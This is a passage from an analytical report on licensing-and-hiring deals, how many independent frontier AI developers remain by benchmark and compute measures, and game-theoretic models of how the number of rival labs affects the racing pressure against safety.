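Far fewer of these labs have shown that they train large general models. Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build an open one, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, was about to launch its first language model in August 2026, one of its investors said in Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. Among the others, Ineffable wants its agents to learn by trial and error in simulations rather than from human text, and Adaption Labs is pursuing smaller models, according to Kahn (2026) in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*. Ricursive Intelligence, whose funding round Fortune (2026) lists among January's largest, makes AI tools for chip design, according to TechCentral.ie.

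| Lab | Where founders came from | Money raised | Stated aim | Trains large models? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI and elsewhere | $8 billion | Safe superintelligence | Yes, by an investor's account | Singh, Globes |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mainly OpenAI | $2 billion, with more under negotiation | AI that extends human will and judgement | Aims to; first product fine-tunes models | Singh |
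| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | $2 billion in October 2025 | An open model | Aims to | Mint |
| Discovery Loop | Google | $1.2 billion | AI for machine learning, science and engineering | Works on its own models; size undisclosed | Dean |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion | Superintelligence through trial and error | Not on human text | City AM |
| AMI Labs | Meta | About $1 billion | AI that understands the physical world | Developing a different design | Ámbito |
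| Emulate | Google DeepMind | Up to $700 million, in talks | Models of simulated worlds | Specialised | Dina |
| Humans& | Anthropic, xAI and Google | $480 million | AI that helps people work together | Unclear | Mint |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | $300 million | Automated scientific research | Unclear | Mint, TechCentral.ie |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | $300 million in one round | AI for chip design | Specialised | Fortune, TechCentral.ie |
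| Mirendil | Anthropic | $200 million | AI for biology and materials science | Unclear | Ámbito, The Decoder |
| Adaption Labs | Cohere | $50 million | AI that needs less computing power | No, prefers smaller models | Kahn |

### Founders who left again

Thinking Machines has lost a large part of its founding team. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in 2025 and was leaving Meta by September 2026 (Albergotti, 2026). In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz moved to OpenAI, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that new general-purpose labs find it hard to compete with established ones. Lilian Weng left in July to rejoin OpenAI, after months of illness (Ramesh, 2026). By November a third of the team had gone, according to Statsenko (2026) of the Russian business site RB.RU.

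Safe Superintelligence lost one of its three founders, Daniel Gross, to Meta, as Globes' Hebrew edition noted. The lab had just over 50 employees two years after its launch, so losing a few more people that senior could seriously damage it.

All of this appears to have been ordinary recruitment, with no licence and no payment to the startup. In February 2026 Globes described seed rounds of $100 million or $200 million as a way for investors to "lock" a team of five to ten leading researchers into a lab before OpenAI, Google or Meta could offer them huge pay packages. Thinking Machines had ten times as much money but could not keep its founders.

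Investors don't seem to have minded much. In November 2026, Thinking Machines was close to raising $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, more than three times its previous one, according to IXBT's *Investors double their bet on Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). As of September, Nvidia was expected to supply about half of the money, according to Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026). Seetharaman's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had also agreed to invest $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence.

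Benkert and colleagues considered investments like these in an extension of their model. A stake can keep a team from a competitor only if it comes with some power to block a sale. Such a stake can be cheaper than hiring the team, and the startup continues to operate. Nvidia and Alphabet may want only a financial return or a customer for their chips and cloud services. But if their contracts let them block a deal with a competitor, the new labs may be less free to choose a buyer than they appear.

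### Did the deals cause the boom?

Most of these labs appeared after the deals of 2024, but timing alone does not show that the deals caused anyone to found them. Former employees of large AI companies also founded Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, in 2021 and 2022, before any such deals had been made. Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence when Microsoft's deal with Inflection was still the only large one.

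There are other good explanations for the new labs. US AI startups raised a record $222 billion in 2025, according to Mint. Many leading researchers believe that models like ChatGPT will never reach human-level intelligence, which gives them a reason to try something else outside the companies that sell them. TechCentral.ie points to the commercial focus of large labs, which leaves less room for exploratory research. Ricursive's founders also thought chipmakers would trust a neutral partner more readily than a competitor such as Google. Some of the money has gone to companies other than AI labs, including $252 million for Merge Labs, which works on connecting brains to computers and had one of the big rounds in Fortune's list.

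Investors have backed Flapping Airplanes even though its three founders did not come from large AI companies and two of them were graduate students at Stanford. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion nine months later, reportedly at a $6 billion valuation, according to UA.News' *Flapping Airplanes raises $1B at $6B valuation*. Its backers may have thought a large firm would hire the team if the research failed, or may simply have believed in the research.

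The record so far counts against Siegel Singh's prediction that capital will dry up. Ineffable, Flapping Airplanes and Discovery Loop each raised $1 billion or more in the nine months after her article appeared. Discovery Loop also received thousands of job applications within a day of its launch, so fear of being left behind has not kept people away from a lab with famous founders. It may still keep them away from labs with lesser-known founders, and more labs might have been founded without the deals.

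A change in the law would allow a better test. If a court or regulator prohibited licensing-and-hiring deals and funding for new labs then fell much more than funding for other startups, it would be reasonable to conclude that investors had been counting on the deals. Until then, the most direct evidence is Butler's remark about Thinking Machines. Meta and OpenAI later hired that lab's founders, and no one has reported any payment to its investors.

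## How many independent frontier developers remain

Researchers have founded labs faster than the deals have removed them, but few of the new labs have released a large general model. The number of frontier developers could therefore have risen or fallen since Microsoft and Inflection announced their deal on 19 March 2024. The direction of the change depends on whether one counts the leading developers, those close behind, or those that can afford the largest training runs.

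### Holders of the record

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Among models that answer without reasoning at length first, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

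On 19 March 2024 Anthropic held the record. Its Claude 3 Opus, less than three weeks old, had 126.5 points and OpenAI's GPT-4 had 126.2, a gap much smaller than either score's margin of error. The same two companies led in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score about a week later, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*.

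A fairer version of this method counts every developer that held the record at some time in the previous twelve months. The count is two in March 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic, and three on 20 November 2026, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro led from 18 November to 11 December 2025. Unless Google takes the lead again by 11 December 2026, the count will drop back to two even though no developer has left.

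No other company has held the record since GPT-4. xAI came closest in July 2025, when Grok 4 fell 0.6 points short. None of the startups in the licensing-and-hiring deals ever led the index, so this method cannot detect their loss. It would also miss the loss of any other lab except two or three.

### Developers within eight points of the best

The table gives each developer's best score on the day of the Inflection announcement and on 13 August 2026, the date of the newest model in Epoch's full table.

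| Developer | Best score, March 2024 | Points behind | Best score, August 2026 | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 126.5 | 0 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 0.3 | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | None | – | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Google | 116.9 | 9.6 | 157.1 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | 112.6 | 13.9 | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| xAI | None | – | 156.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | 95.6 | 30.9 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Meta | 113.6 | 12.9 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
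| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 98.2 | 28.3 | 152.0 | 10.5 |
| Thinking Machines | Not yet founded | – | 150.2 | 12.3 |
| MiniMax | None | – | 147.8 | 14.7 |
| Nvidia | 107.2 | 19.3 | 143.1 | 19.4 |
| Mistral | 121.0 | 5.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 |
| Microsoft | 107.4 | 19.1 | 131.0 (from 2024) | 31.4 |
| Amazon | None | – | 123.9 (from 2024) | 38.6 |

Any cutoff is arbitrary, but eight points falls in a gap in the August 2026 figures, between Meta (7.3 points behind) and the next developer, Z.ai (10.5 points behind). By this cutoff, three developers were near the frontier in March 2024 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral) and eight in August 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta).

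The figure of three for March 2024 is too low. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, and its table omits Inflection-2.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Ultra was Google's largest model at the time, so Google's score comes from the smaller Gemini 1.0 Pro. Inflection's own results put Inflection-2.5 close to GPT-4. Adding Google and Inflection brings the March 2024 count to five, and the count still rises to eight later.

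The eight-point standard was stricter in August 2026 than in March 2024, because eight points amounted to about seven months of progress at the later rate and about sixteen at the earlier one. A limit of six months, measured from when the record first passed a developer's current score, gives two developers in March 2024 (OpenAI and Anthropic) and five in August 2026 (those two plus Moonshot, Google and Alibaba). xAI misses by less than a tenth of a point. The six-month limit is crude for 2024 because GPT-4 led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* noted in July 2026.

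The scores are also too imprecise to rank the developers that trail the leaders. Epoch's 90% range is 154.7 to 159.7 for Moonshot's best model and 153.4 to 157.8 for Meta's, so Meta may well be ahead of Moonshot. Epoch also revises its estimates. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 points, but by November it had 169.

A single model release can change the count more than two years of deals can. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points, three behind the leaders. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Argon fell to eight points behind. Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta would each have had to gain between 9 and 11 points in three months to stay within eight points of the lead. One of them may have done so, since Moonshot gained almost seven points between June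 and July, but it is unlikely that all five did.

The known November 2026 scores therefore confirm only three developers near the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Another index has the same top three. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third.

### Chinese developers and in-house programmes

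Three of the eight developers in August are Chinese. Moonshot and DeepSeek are startups, while Alibaba is a large technology firm with its own AI programme. Z.ai falls outside the eight-point limit, and Xiaomi, a phone maker that also trains large models, has no score in Epoch's table.

The next table shows how the count changes with a tighter or looser limit, and when the count excludes some kinds of developer. The figures for March 2024 include Google and Inflection. The last column leaves out Google, Meta and Alibaba, which develop AI inside much larger businesses, but keeps xAI, which SpaceX bought only in 2026.

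| Limit | All developers, March 2024 to August 2026 | Without Chinese developers | Without large firms' in-house programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2–4 to 2 | 2–4 to 2 | 2–3 to 2 |
| 6 points | 5 to 4 | 5 to 3 | 4 to 3 |
| 8 points | 5 to 8 | 5 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| 10 points | 6 to 8 | 5 to 5 | 5 to 5 |

Almost the whole rise comes from China. At eight points, the number without Chinese developers is five at both dates, with xAI and Meta replacing Inflection and Mistral. At six points, the number falls whether or not Chinese developers are included. The same scores may therefore support either a claim that the field is shrinking or a claim that it is growing, depending on whether six or eight points is used.

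Whether to include the Chinese labs depends partly on the purpose of the count. They compete with American developers and would have to be part of any worldwide safety agreement, but an American law would not bind what they train in China. Epoch AI has found some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise harder for benchmarks, so the Chinese labs' open models may trail closed ones by more than their scores suggest. The labs are also at a disadvantage in computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

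Of the in-house programmes at Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, only Meta's comes within eight points, and Meta was training models long before the deals began. Nvidia's best model was about as far behind in August 2026 as in March 2024, before any of Poolside's engineers could have helped. The scores for Microsoft and Amazon are nearly two years old and leave out newer work, including the specialised models Microsoft released in November 2026, so they can't show that either company is far behind today. There is also no independent evidence that either is near the frontier.

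### Developers above a compute threshold

A third method ignores how well a model performs and counts the developers that have trained one with more than a set amount of computing. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk. For most language models, the amount is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold.

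In March 2024 OpenAI and Google were above the threshold by outside estimates. Inflection said it had used about 10²⁵ operations to train Inflection-2, which is at the threshold. Anthropic and Mistral published no figures, but their largest models were probably close. The count is therefore between three and five.

By late 2026 at least five developers had passed the threshold: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Others probably had too, because a fixed threshold becomes cheaper to reach every year. A count like this can hardly fall unless developers close, and it will eventually include companies far from the frontier.

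The threshold could instead rise with the frontier. Epoch estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold each year. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations in March 2024 corresponds to about 7 × 10²⁶ in November 2026. Nobody outside the labs can apply that threshold reliably, because the leaders no longer disclose enough about their training runs. The closest substitute is Epoch's list of leading developers whose total computing power it tracks, and that list has the same five names.

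Computing power is also an imperfect guide to capability. According to DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the fixed threshold, but the model scored 133 on the ECI, well above GPT-4. This method is the least reliable of the three for deciding who is near the frontier, and is more useful for identifying who could pay for another attempt to reach it.

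### The effective number of developers

All these counts give a company that barely qualifies the same weight as the market leader. The effective number of developers corrects for this. If each developer has a share s of whatever matters, such as users or computing power, the effective number is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …).

Five developers with equal shares have an effective number of five. The number falls as the shares become less equal.

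Suppose five developers have shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The squares are 0.09, 0.0625, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.01, which add up to 0.225, so N is 1/0.225, or 4.4. If the smallest joins the largest, four developers remain, with shares of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, and N falls to 3.5. If the smallest joins the fourth instead, four developers also remain, but their shares are 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and N is 3.9.

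The difference arises because combining shares a and b adds 2ab to the sum of squares. If the smallest developer joins the largest, the sum rises by 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06, twice as much as if it joins the fourth-largest. A licensing-and-hiring deal can also have a third outcome, because the buyer gets the startup's team but not necessarily its users. If the smallest developer closes and its users spread across the other four in proportion to their size, N is 3.8.

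The two kinds of count can differ widely. In the CMA's data on visits to 14 chatbots, ChatGPT's share was at least 60%, so the sum of squared shares was at least 0.36 and the effective number of chatbots, N, was at most 2.8. Combining Pi and Copilot, each with a share below 5%, would have added no more than 0.005 to the sum and lowered N by less than 0.1.

By this measure, the Inflection deal hardly mattered. But shares of computing power would better indicate who could train the next frontier model, and Inflection's share of computing power was presumably larger than its share of visits. The labs don't publish enough data to calculate these shares.

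### Are OpenAI and Anthropic independent?

Every count so far treats OpenAI and Anthropic as separate from the companies that fund them and supply their computing power. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC put the total investment at more than $20 billion and noted that all three cloud providers also develop AI. Each provider is therefore a rival that might in principle be able to overrule its partner.

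The staff reviewed internal documents that the companies had to hand over and found that the cloud providers had received equity and a share of revenue. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement* adds that the labs had to spend large sums on their partners' cloud services and that the partners shared important resources and information. The labs also got computing power at a discount, according to heise online's *Microsoft, Google*. Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships* describes the result as circular spending, in which an investor's money comes back to it as payment for cloud services.

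The control test depends mainly on what FTC staff called "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights", which the cloud providers held "to varying degrees" (quoted in *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships*, 2025). A right to be consulted doesn't let a provider block a lab's decisions. An exclusivity right may restrict where a lab buys computing power or sells its models, but it doesn't usually decide what the lab trains. Control rights could be more serious if they covered releases or safety work. One commissioner dissented in part from the report (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

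Both labs have changed their terms since then. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of OpenAI's reorganised company and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI has found other suppliers. Heffernan (2026), in *The State of the AI Market in Wartime*, counts announced plans for 26 gigawatts of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, though the Nvidia part began as a letter of intent. A 27% holder can't outvote everyone else, so OpenAI passes the control test unless its contracts give Microsoft a veto over training or releases. OpenAI still appears to be privately held, so less is public about its contracts than about Anthropic's.

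Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its filing showed that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. These shares carry no votes. Amazon also holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.8% if it converted them all, but it chose to keep a cap on its ownership.

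Anthropic's seven founders vote together through a company that has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon and Google cannot overrule Anthropic by voting, even together.

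The suppliers could still have leverage over Anthropic through the computing power they provide. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it isn't about to run short. But if its sales fell sharply, it might have to seek easier terms from suppliers that are also its competitors, and they could ask for something in return. Having more than one large supplier reduces this risk.

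Under the definition used here, OpenAI and Anthropic both count as independent. A looser test that treated a large stake as control would count Google and Anthropic as one developer, reducing November's three frontier developers to two. It would also be hard to decide how large a stake should count. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet all bought Anthropic shares in a private placement alongside the listing, and Microsoft already owned a large part of OpenAI. If any shareholding were enough to combine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would count as a single developer, although they compete for the same customers and decide separately what to release.

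### Exits and entries

The ledger explains how the number within eight points of the best went from five in March 2024 to eight in August 2026.

| Change | Developers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Left through a licensing-and-hiring deal | Inflection | −1 |
| Left by another route | Mistral, which fell behind | −1 |
| In-house programmes that caught up | Alibaba, Meta | +2 |
| In-house programmes begun or enlarged, not shown to be near the frontier | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | 0 |
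| Startups founded before March 2024 that caught up | xAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek | +3 |
| Labs founded since March 2024 | Thinking Machines; others without a scored model | 0 |

If the March 2024 count included Adept and Character.AI, it would start at seven, and there would be two more exits through deals. Neither company has a score in Epoch's table. SpaceX's takeover of xAI did not change the count.

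All five newcomers to the group already existed when Microsoft hired Inflection's team. None of the labs from the recent boom has joined the group so far. Of these, Thinking Machines came closest, with a model about ten months behind the record in August 2026. In November it released Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model that scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

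On the August figures, the number of developers near the frontier does not fall overall. There might have been nine if Inflection had not made its deal and had kept up. On the November scores, the number falls from five to three, because Inflection and Mistral are no longer counted and none of the newcomers is confirmed as close enough. The deals account for at most half of that fall, or three-quarters if Adept and Character.AI are included.

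Those shares are based on the assumption that the absorbed labs would have stayed near the frontier on their own. Mistral's record makes that doubtful. Mistral began 5.5 points behind the best model and kept its team, yet by August 2026 it was 20 points behind. Inflection would have needed to do much better than Mistral to remain in the count.

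## Fewer developers and the race between them

Having fewer frontier developers could make AI safer if each took more care when it had fewer rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this idea. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and any of them can go faster by skimping on precautions. Adding teams to the model usually makes a disaster more likely.

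### How the model works

Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score finishes first, and only its safety level then affects the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is the loss it suffers from the rival's win. A team doesn't care who builds the AI if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, teams tend to differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely makes up the difference.

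Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, the smaller of µ/(en) and 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader sets its safety level according to how far ahead it is.

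The table shows the chance of disaster that the paper's formulas give for e = 1 and µ = 4.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 32% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 8 | 50% | 56% | 59% |

In this model, risk is always lowest when the teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The ranking of the other two columns can reverse if enmity is low and the teams are similar in skill.

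More teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the stronger of two.

### Why the lead matters more than the number

The case in which everyone knows everyone's capability seems closest to the present, since developers publish benchmark results and outsiders rank their models. It is also easy to work through. Suppose the runner-up is behind the leader by Δ, and the leader has chosen safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then finish first and get about s − Δ on average. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking pays if

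s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would have a reason to undercut it.

The number of teams does not appear in this rule. It matters only because the best two of many teams are likely to be closer together than the best two of a few. With µ = 4, the average lead is 1.33 for two teams, 1 for three and 0.67 for five. Averaging the leader's risk over every possible lead gives the paper's formula for the chance of disaster when µ is at least e:

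1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

With e = 1 and µ = 4, this is 1 − 4/3 + 27/48, or 23%, for two teams. It is 1 − 1 + 81/256, or 32%, for three teams and 1 − 4/6 + 729/6144, or 45%, for five.

The other quantities can matter as much as the number of teams. With five teams and µ doubled to 8, the risk is 27%, which is lower than with three teams at µ = 4. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about µ because it depends mostly on the technology. They see more hope in lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or running joint projects, and they consider mergers the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. A single team would have no rivals to race, but a single project has its own dangers.

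### Who gets the absorbed team

The following example applies Armstrong and colleagues' rule to deals in which one developer hires another's staff, which they did not study. Three teams have capabilities of 3.0, 2.7 and 2.0, and e = 1. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so its safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. One of the teams then disappears in a licensing-and-hiring deal.

| What happens | Leader's margin | Risk of disaster |
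|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.3 | 70% |
| The weakest team disappears and nobody gets stronger | 0.3 | 70% |
| The leader absorbs the weakest team and gains 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The runner-up absorbs the weakest team and gains 0.2 | 0.1 | 90% |
| The runner-up disappears and nobody gets stronger | 1.0 | 0% |

Every deal in the table reduces the number of teams from three to two, yet the risk afterwards ranges from 0% to 90%. Two teams are safer than three on average when nobody yet knows how capable each will be. A particular deal can still make the race more dangerous once the teams' relative positions are set.

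Microsoft's deal with Inflection looks most like a case where a trailing team disappears and no leading developer gets stronger, at least if OpenAI counts as separate from Microsoft. On this reading, the deal removed a frontier developer without making the race safer.

Google's deal with Character.AI is closer to the case in which a trailing developer gains, because Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. It briefly took the lead in late 2025. If Noam Shazeer's team helped narrow the gap, then under the rule the deal made the race more dangerous while Google was catching up, though a competition regulator would normally welcome a closer contest for the lead.

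Nvidia is too far behind for the people it hires from Poolside to affect the leader's margin yet, but they would if its models became good enough to threaten the leader. This analysis can only give the direction of the effect, because nobody knows how to convert a few points on a benchmark index into units of c, or how much capability a hired team adds.

### Is there a finish line?

The rule holds only if there is one race with one winner. Critics writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that competition in AI has no finish line. They say rivals copy and reverse-engineer new methods so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up a developer's competitors, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let the first company keep its market.

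The record of the past two years mostly supports them. The lead on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Some of those changes may have been a company overtaking its own older model, but no lead in that period decided the race. The index covers only models that Epoch has been able to test, so a company with unreleased models may have had a longer lead than the scores show.

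The lead changed 17 times among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alone, so removing weaker developers would not have made the race less close. These changes do not show whether any of the three cut its safety work to get ahead.

The race could still end decisively later. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race between states to build AI far beyond human ability. They argue that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities jumped very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Armstrong and colleagues' model may therefore fit a short final stretch of the race better than the years before it.

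### What more rivals do in newer models

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research (fixed at 5%) and making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. The first lab to reach the end of the period doesn't necessarily win the prize, but arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

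A lab in this model will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by enough. With N labs, the reduction has to be at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB),

where r is the monthly rate at which labs discount future profits and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. This threshold rises with N for two reasons. Each lab bears only one Nth of the danger that its own speed creates, and each additional rival is one more competitor from which it might take the prize. Gan sets r at 0.25% and κ at 7.5% a month, and makes the prize three times as valuable as each lab's business.

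| Labs | Reduction in danger needed, per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the most possible) | 81% |

Gan took the 75% for three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The figures for two and four labs follow from those choices, so none of these percentages is a forecast. With three labs, halving κ cuts the risk to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than removing one lab achieves. Making the lead less decisive may therefore reduce the risk as much as having fewer labs.

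Gan also assumes that each lab has its own computing power, so going from three labs to two removes a third of the industry's chips. Real deals don't work that way, since the buyer usually has plenty of chips for its new staff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models something closer to a merger, in which the industry has a fixed pool of resources. Dividing that pool among more firms leads them to put more of it into speed and less into safety, which raises the risk that artificial general intelligence ends in catastrophe.

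A licensing-and-hiring deal can also give a team more resources. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. When there are few firms, they can put some of the extra resources into safety. Above the critical level, firms race even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

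Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources to work on both safety and capability. The licensing-and-hiring deals have done something similar without government planning, by moving researchers from poor labs to rich firms. But nothing in the published terms obliges a buyer to spend more on safety. It is also unclear whether the industry is above or below the critical level, which determines whether richer teams make it safer.

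Both models support Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that more rivals generally mean more danger. Gan adds, though, that each lab may slow down as others join if every lab brings its own fixed amount of danger instead of a share of a fixed total. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

### When rivals can respond to each other

If only two developers remained, they might still race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race forever or pace themselves by waiting for safety research to catch up.

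Suppose two firms are level with each other and with safety research. Suppose also that their profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and that safety research advances at half their top speed. The firms would give up growth of 10% a year by keeping pace with safety research. They therefore do better by keeping pace if racing brings a risk of disaster of more than about 10% a year.

That doesn't guarantee that they will. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium in which each firm's choice depends on the current positions. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium of this kind. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or slow down, because neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman describe the race between states similarly, as a trust dilemma in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would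 too. In this middle range, removing a third competitor would not determine whether the remaining two raced.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about secrecy. In their model, firms find it harder to pace themselves when capabilities stay hidden until release, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond later, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. The newer assumption that firms can respond to each other is more realistic, because developers release models every few months and watch each other constantly. Openness about internal models may therefore help two or three developers hold back, even though it increases the risk in the 2013 model.

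Gan goes further and considers labs that publish every discovery about capability immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together, however many there were. Nvidia wants Poolside's engineers to work on open-weight models, which is a small step toward this kind of openness. But a developer can release an open-weight model after months of private work without revealing how it made the model, so much of the race would remain.

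Developers also learn from each other's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a technology now or test it first. Releasing early wins customers but may reveal that the technology is unsafe. The advantage of being first can push both firms to release too soon. But if their technologies are very similar and private testing is unreliable, a firm may wait to see what goes wrong when its rival releases first.

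A race to the bottom becomes more likely in this model as the two technologies become more alike, because both are then more likely to be safe and being first is worth more. Absorbing labs that use unusual methods might therefore make such a race more likely, since the remaining developers could come to resemble each other more. However, the model always has two firms, so it does not cover what happens when a third disappears.

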